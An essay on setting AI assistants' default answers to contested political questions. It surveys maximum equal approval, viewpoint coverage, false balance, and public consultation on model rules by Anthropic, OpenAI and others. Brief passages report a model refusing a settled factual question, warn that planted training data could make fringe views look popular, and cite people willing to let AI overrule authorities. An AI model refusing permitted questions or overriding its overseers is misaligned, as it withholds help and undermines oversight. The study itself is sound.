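The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. The algorithm found nine viewpoints on the death penalty.

| Model | Viewpoints covered, out of 9 | Participants who held them |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6 | 46% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 5 | 44% |
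| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 41% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3 | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 | 3% |

Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 covered the same number of viewpoints, but Llama 4's belonged to six times as many people. Only about 60 people answered each question, so the two viewpoints that Claude covered probably had one person each. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version of the score that weights viewpoints by how many people hold them, which seems better for questions like this one. On it, the models averaged 0.48. Covering only the most common viewpoint on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher.

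These results look much worse than PARETO's, but the two studies used different standards. A rating of 4 out of 5 equals 0.75 on PARETO's scale, and the balanced answer's average rating was below that on both sides. OvertonBench also tested older models, and asked people whether an answer represented their view, not whether they approved of it.

A high coverage score doesn't guarantee that people will see an answer as neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models' coverage scores with the political slant ratings collected by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and models with higher coverage tended to be rated as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, that could easily be chance. Still, a bland centrist reply could seem neutral while representing hardly anyone's views.

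Stray and colleagues object that a coverage score never falls when a model adds another perspective, however long and unreadable the answer gets. Wu and Bodhwani suggest pairing coverage with validity, the share of an answer's viewpoints that people hold or consider defensible. If people hold six views and an answer lists all six plus four that nobody holds or considers defensible, its coverage is 1 but its validity is only 0.6. Validity would fall when an answer includes such views, but not when it is merely too long. A developer could use coverage to find missing views and both sides' approval to decide whether adding them improved the answer.

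### Who counts as a side

PARETO gave participants two positions to choose from on each issue. For example, they could favor or oppose the death penalty for people convicted of murder. Someone who would execute only mass murderers had to pick a side, and the average for that side could hide their objections. For gun control, the researchers considered three common survey questions and chose one that contrasts stricter controls with broad gun rights. Another question might have divided people differently.

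It made sense to define sides by issue rather than by party. Most participants held a mix of conservative and liberal positions, and opinions on the death penalty and labor unions were only weakly related to the main left–right divide. Ratings by Democrats and Republicans would therefore be a poor substitute for ratings by opponents and supporters of the death penalty.

For issues with more than two positions, Stray and colleagues suggest proportionally representative clustering. It chooses k positions to represent n people and guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people with similar enough views. With 1,000 people and five positions, a group needs 200 members, or 20% of the public. Stray thinks that comparing more than about three to five groups may be impractical, so this guarantee wouldn't cover the small religious minority in the example about animal slaughter. A developer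 who wants to include people whom a policy affects deeply would need a separate rule.

A cutoff based on popularity also gives people a reason to make a fringe view look popular, and Stray warns that someone could do this by planting text in a model's training data. Stray would sometimes include fringe views anyway. If the user believes the earth is flat, for example, Stray would have the assistant present the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the arguments for a round earth prove more convincing.

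Critics may worry that such answers spread dangerous ideas. Stray and colleagues reply that an idea with enough believers to cause a recognizable controversy is no longer fringe, and that factions shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They make an exception for views such as incitement to imminent violence. Their reply is stronger for common views than for rare ones, since an assistant that explains a fringe view to everyone could win it new believers.

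### Equal approval for unequal sides

Suppose 90% of the public is on one side of an issue. The larger side scores one answer 0.75 and the smaller side scores it 0.50, while both sides score a second answer 0.65. If both answers are on the frontier, the rule picks the second, although its average approval across the public is 0.65, compared with 0.725 for the first. Each member of the smaller side in effect has nine times as much influence as each member of the larger side.

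Stray and colleagues defend giving both sides equal weight regardless of size. They argue that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would want this, and that it helps offset the disadvantage of small groups, which tend to have less power. To the objection that the smaller side is sometimes the more powerful one, they answer that people often dispute who has the power, and that openly favoring the weaker side would drive the other away. They also accept that approval proportional to each side's size might sometimes be preferable.

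Wikipedia's editors now give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, so a view held by millions may get little space if few such sources take it seriously. Stray presents maximum equal approval as a way to quantify Wikipedia's policy, but it fits the early version of that policy better than the current one.

The rule has a less obvious weakness, which is that it rewards the side that is harder to please. Suppose both sides would honestly give an even-handed answer 0.68, while an answer tilted toward side 1 would get 0.73 from side 1 and 0.61 from side 2. If side 1 marks every answer down by 0.12, the scores become:

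| Answer | Side 1 | Side 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Tilted toward side 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |

The rule now picks the tilted answer. Side 1 might mark answers down on purpose, or because it trusts AI less. PARETO shows little sign of this, since the two sides' average scores for the balanced answer differed by only 0.01. But its participants weren't deciding how a popular assistant would answer, and people who were might rate more strategically.

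### False balance and accuracy

On a factual question, maximum equal approval could produce false balance, making a weak view look as strong as a well-supported one. Suppose an assistant says that humans cause global warming, and scores 0.85 with people who accept this and 0.25 with people who deny it. If it instead said, wrongly, that climate scientists are evenly split, it would score 0.50 with the first group and 0.60 with the second. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so both can be on the frontier, and the false answer has the smaller gap between its scores.

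Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions about values. They asked about a carbon tax, for example, not whether the climate is changing. A developer would also have to check whether evidence settles a question before applying the rule. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger rejects the idea of false balance altogether. He argues that avoiding it means picking winners and losers, which is "the reverse of neutral". His warning is fair on questions of value, where people can use the charge of false balance to shut out a view they dislike. It is much weaker on factual questions such as the shape of the earth, where declining to pick a winner misinforms the person who asked.

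Models might also show false balance when a user sounds doubtful about established science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models for this and didn't find it. One, a Llama model, used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus when users expressed skepticism.

Even questions about values involve facts, and people's approval of an answer is a poor test of whether its facts are right. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to state arguments "directly as facts" in PARETO's one-sided answers, which were then condensed into the balanced answers. A balanced answer written this way could say in one paragraph that executions deter murder and in the next that they don't, leaving the reader to guess which is true. None of the seven statements was about whether an answer was accurate. When participants liked a balanced answer, they mentioned factual accuracy 13%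 of the time and supporting evidence 3% of the time, compared with 24% and 10% when they liked a default answer.

Stray and colleagues expect the rule to encourage accuracy anyway, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They cite research suggesting that political motives help crowds check facts, but say the effect on assistants still needs testing. But they also cite studies of news credibility which found that people's ratings of accuracy, fairness and objectivity rise and fall together. If people judge accuracy largely by whether they like a text, they may miss false claims that help their side and object to true ones that hurt it.

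An assistant should still report how strong the evidence on deterrence is, even if that lowers one side's approval.

### Who did the rating

PARETO's participants were volunteers on Prolific, so they may differ from other Americans in ways that weighting can't correct. They were mostly women, and their average age was about 40. The researchers set quotas of 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals. Conservatives were slower to sign up, so the researchers raised the payment from $2.25 to $3 to fill that quota.

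Because the study averages approval separately on each side, having too many liberals in the sample wouldn't by itself bias the comparison. Stray and colleagues also found that age, sex, ethnicity and employment had little effect on ratings. The more serious risk is that conservatives who join Prolific may be more comfortable with technology, or more tolerant of opposing arguments, than conservatives who don't. If so, the balanced answer could do worse with the wider public. Repeating the study with a probability panel would test this, as would repeating it in another country, where the sides may be quite different.

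An assistant also has to answer questions that nobody has surveyed. Stray suggests training a model to predict each side's approval, but the evidence from OvertonBench is not encouraging. In its pilot study, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted people's ratings from only their age, sex, ethnicity and party, and was off by an average of 1.4 points on the five-point scale. In the full study, the model was instead given what each person had written and their ratings of the other seven answers to the same question. Its error was 0.66, compared with 0.70 from averaging those seven ratings, which a developer would not have for a new question.

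Gemini was better at comparing models than at predicting individual people's ratings, and its ranking of the eight models correlated at 0.88 with the human one. But it ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while human raters placed it second to last. A developer could use predictions like these to discard weak drafts, then ask people on both sides to rate a sample of the assistant's real answers on the contested topics that users raise most.

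## Asking the public to write the rules

PARETO's participants judged finished answers. A developer can also consult the public earlier, by asking what rules an assistant should follow when it writes answers.

### Two questions about abortion

Asking people whether abortion should be legal is different from asking them what an assistant should say when someone raises that question. The second question calls for a rule, such as giving the best case for each side, rather than their own position.

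People on opposite sides can agree on a rule because neither side can count on controlling the assistant. An opponent of abortion might like an assistant that argued against it, but the people who build assistants may disagree with her, and the same assistant talks to her children. PARETO's averages give a rough idea of the trade-off. Conservatives rated answers that argued their own side 0.74, answers that argued the other side 0.47 and balanced answers 0.68. If p is the chance that their side gets to choose the slant, they should prefer a slanted assistant only when

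0.74p + 0.47(1 − p) > 0.68

which requires p to be above 0.78. The liberal ratings give the same threshold. Approval ratings are a crude measure of how much people care, but few partisans could be 78% sure of winning.

The agreement may be shallow, since people can all endorse "be unbiased" and mean different things by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI* (2026), an analysis of people's stated preferences about AI, concludes that developers who pursue a single aligned model rely on an "illusion of consensus".

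### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented attempt to train a model on the public's rules. Anthropic made the attempt in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that consults the public about AI.

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants had to vote on at least 30 before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a model of the time couldn't carry out, such as reporting illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

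An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of group A that agreed multiplied by the share of group B that agreed:

score = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates penalizes statements that only one group likes. Suppose everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, which is about 90% of all participants. It scores 0.70, while a statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74.

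The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude. The cutoff score was 0.723. They reworded each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that", because the training method has a model compare pairs of replies against written principles. They then trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's.

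About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity, showing all sides of an issue, and accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a test for stereotypes, and did about as well on language and math.

The public's model scored two to three points lower on OpinionQA for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this was because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for impartiality, and a model trained to be impartial matched their opinions less well. Training for a higher alignment score would have worked against the rules the public chose.

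The same model was more forthcoming when evidence could settle the question. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists agree that the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. These are a few selected examples, and the researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. They also didn't ask the public what to do when two principles conflict, which left that decision to the model.

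### What OpenAI asked for and what it turned down

OpenAI's Collective Alignment team, formed in January 2024, grew out of ten grants for experiments in democratic input, Silicon Republic reports. The team's 2025 study asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge replies rather than write rules. Each participant read five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices.

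OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec. Agreement was high on objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned these gaps into proposed rules in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, which a model checked against people's written reasons. The researcher-led approach identified some things that the automated one missed, such as that participants wanted the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt.

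OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists the results. OpenAI clarified that its model may write political content for a broad audience about any topic, politician or party, as long as the content doesn't exploit particular people's characteristics to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share of participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed this until it had done more work on safeguards.

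The two political proposals concern what users may ask the model to write. They don't change the model's answer to someone who asks about abortion without requesting a particular view.

A successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that. It published criteria from the same participants for good replies to 986 requests. People rated suggested criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. One request asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The criteria with positive ratings included presenting arguments for and against so that users could reach their own conclusion. Taking "a clear, one-sided stance" had a negative average rating. Only the participant who added a criterion rated it, so some ratings reflect one person's wish.

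OpenAI also made a shorter list for each request, of up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. The criteria for basic income are thorough pros and cons, evidence from real trials and a discussion of how the payments affect people's incentive to work. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the biases of the dominant views among participants. They then had 982 people rank new replies. The reply that scored better on the criteria won a little over 60% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance, so even criteria that people wrote for a specific question only modestly predict which reply another person will prefer.

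### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project now runs its own consultations, Global Dialogues, every other month. It recruits people in about 70 countries, who give their opinions and reasons on an AI-assisted website that translates between languages. The project then looks for both majority views and minority concerns. A companion platform, Weval, turns views and concerns like these into tests for AI models.

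According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, 28% of participants would let an AI overrule existing rules or authorities when its own calculations favored doing so.

The organization's most relevant work on default positions was a separate exercise in the United States. About 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives worked out what would make an AI politically biased, producing 400 test questions and 107 criteria. The organization reports "over 70% consensus across political groups". This supports the idea that people who disagree about politics can agree on rules for discussing it, though participants could still have disagreed sharply on a few of the criteria.

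The Collective Intelligence Project lists Meta, Cohere and Taiwan's digital ministry among those that used findings from the dialogues to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It doesn't name any rule about contested questions that a developer adopted or rejected as a result.

### What people think after discussion

Voting on one-line statements is quick, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that it can miss the reasoning behind people's views. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, gives people more time. The organizers survey a random sample, give participants briefing materials that set out competing arguments, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. They then repeat the survey. A control group that doesn't take part in the discussions helps separate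 their effect from that of outside events.

In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues gathered about 500 US voters for an event called America in One Room. One proposal would have made undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States. Republican support for it fell from 79% to 40%.

Supporters of the method argue that the 40% is a better guide than the 79%, because it reflects what people think once they have heard the facts and the other side. This answers the objection that polls record uninformed opinions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) applies the argument to AI by using deliberative poll results as a standard for judging how models influence users' views.

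But after such a large shift, it matters a great deal who wrote the briefing materials. Republicans who never attended still hold their original views, and they would think an assistant that took its position from the second survey was misrepresenting the public. The method is easier to justify when the question is how an assistant should behave. Few people have thought about how a chatbot should discuss abortion, so there is less settled opinion to override.

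Technology companies already use deliberative polls. Stanford CDDRL, a research center on democracy, describes a Meta forum on generative AI with 1,545 participants. A later one, which Meta ran with companies including Microsoft and PayPal, brought together 503 people in India and the United States. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the later forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. The answers can help a company design a product, but they don't settle what an assistant should say about abortion.

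### Group statements drafted by AI

Deliberation is slow and expensive, so researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator to help with it, named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Tessler and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

Members of a small group write down their opinions on a social or political question. The system drafts several statements that the group might endorse, predicts how each member would rank them and puts forward the one with the best overall ranking. The members criticize it, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them more informative, clearer and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together. The researchers also used the system for a virtual citizens'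 assembly with a representative sample of UK residents.

A group statement on abortion would make a poor default answer because it would present what one group could agree on and might leave out the positions that divided them. The system seems better suited to drafting the rule. Each member could say how an assistant should handle the question, and the group could criticize the system's draft until most of them accepted it.

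Newer systems also let AI agents hold the discussion, as Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) propose in *Habermolt*. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. Most preferred joining the discussion themselves to sending an agent, but they preferred sending an agent to giving their views to a single AI that decided alone.

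In separate tests with simulated people, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence over the result. People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore get more than an equal say. The simulations also suggest that people can agree on wording too easily. In 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, the participants' representatives agreed at the earliest possible point. Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets because spending more on one priority means spending less on another, and this brought out real disagreement. People may agree just as easily to a rule like "Be fair to both sides" until they have to decide how much of an answer each side gets.

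### Who takes part and who sets the agenda

About 1,000 people is a small group to represent everyone who uses an assistant. The participants in both constitution-writing and ranking also chose to take part, and weighting can't fully correct for that. The 2023 exercise screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, when only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English.

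Small samples are less of a problem for finding good rules than for measuring opinion. One participant can point out that an answer on abortion ignores disabled people, and this is useful whether 2% or 20% of the public would have raised it. A developer can also repeat the exercise with different people. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process in which experts refined a draft policy, members of the public revised it, and a larger public sample judged the result. The researchers used it to write guidelines for AI assistants on vaccines, medical advice, and wars and conflicts. Each run took two weeks and cost about $10,000, which a large AI company could afford.

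The organizer's control over the agenda is harder to fix. Huang and colleagues chose the opening statements, removed others and based the number of principles on Anthropic's own constitution. Their cutoff was above the median score of 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements failed. OpenAI chose the requests and the replies that people ranked. Readers' impressions of the results can also depend on which summary they read. The Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025 reports that 58% of participants thought AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives, while its *How the World Lives with AI* gives 37% for government representatives. The questions may have differed.

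Publishing the data helps because outsiders can then try a different cutoff or check a summary. Anthropic's partners and OpenAI both published theirs. But the data can't show how people would have answered a question nobody asked, so participants should also be able to add questions before voting starts.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI involves "a kind of rule by the majority", in which principles that most participants chose govern everyone else. This objection is partly met by the scoring rule, which requires much more than a majority. Under a cutoff of 0.723, a statement fails if more than about 28% of either group withholds agreement, even if the other group is unanimous. About a tenth of all participants can therefore block a statement if they all belong to the smaller group.

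That protects minorities from rules they dislike, but it also removes the rules that people disagree about most. For example, both groups might accept "present all sides", but one might block a rule requiring answers on abortion to discuss the fetus's interests, and the other might block a rule requiring them to discuss the risks of illegal abortions. The developer would then have to decide both points. It could start with the agreed rules and settle the rest by having people on both sides rate sample answers.

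### When the company can say no

None of these exercises obliged a developer to adopt the result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and cryptocurrency, concludes that efforts to make alignment democratic "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted". That is a little too harsh on OpenAI, which did change its rules, although the political change it made was a clarification. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt proposals that affect rules with higher authority, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules.

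A binding vote could be worse. Participants in OpenAI's study judged replies one at a time, without considering what would happen if political campaigns sent millions of personalized messages. OpenAI was probably right to reject their proposal on tailored political content. A company may also have evidence of misuse that participants haven't seen.

A public process can be justified even if the public doesn't always get its way. Huang and colleagues draw on Gabriel's argument that people may accept principles they disagree with if the procedure for choosing them gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a system meant to strengthen it, in which people vote on a proposal, see where they stand among the other participants and then hear others explain their reasons. But people have little reason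 to consent to a process if the company can ignore the result without explanation.

A developer could promise in advance to publish every proposal that reached a set level of support, along with whether it adopted the proposal and why. It could also show participants the final wording and ask whether it reflected what they meant. OpenAI published reasons for its main refusals but didn't check its final proposals with participants, and it lists that omission among the study's limitations.

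Rules written in one country also affect users in others. The 2023 constitution came only from Americans, and about a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States. One request in CoVal was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under some criteria, the answer should leave out moral and religious commentary, while under others it should include Islamic context or discuss men's power over women. A worldwide average of such ratings would mostly reflect the countries that supplied the most participants.

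OpenAI suggests that future work could define several defaults for people with different values. If each country ran its own process, more people would have a say in the rules they live with, though a national majority could still write rules that silence a minority. Countries could instead share a rule against praising or condemning either side, and let local participants decide which arguments an answer should include. An answer about polygyny in Senegal could then explain its religious background and its effects on women without telling the user whether to approve of it.
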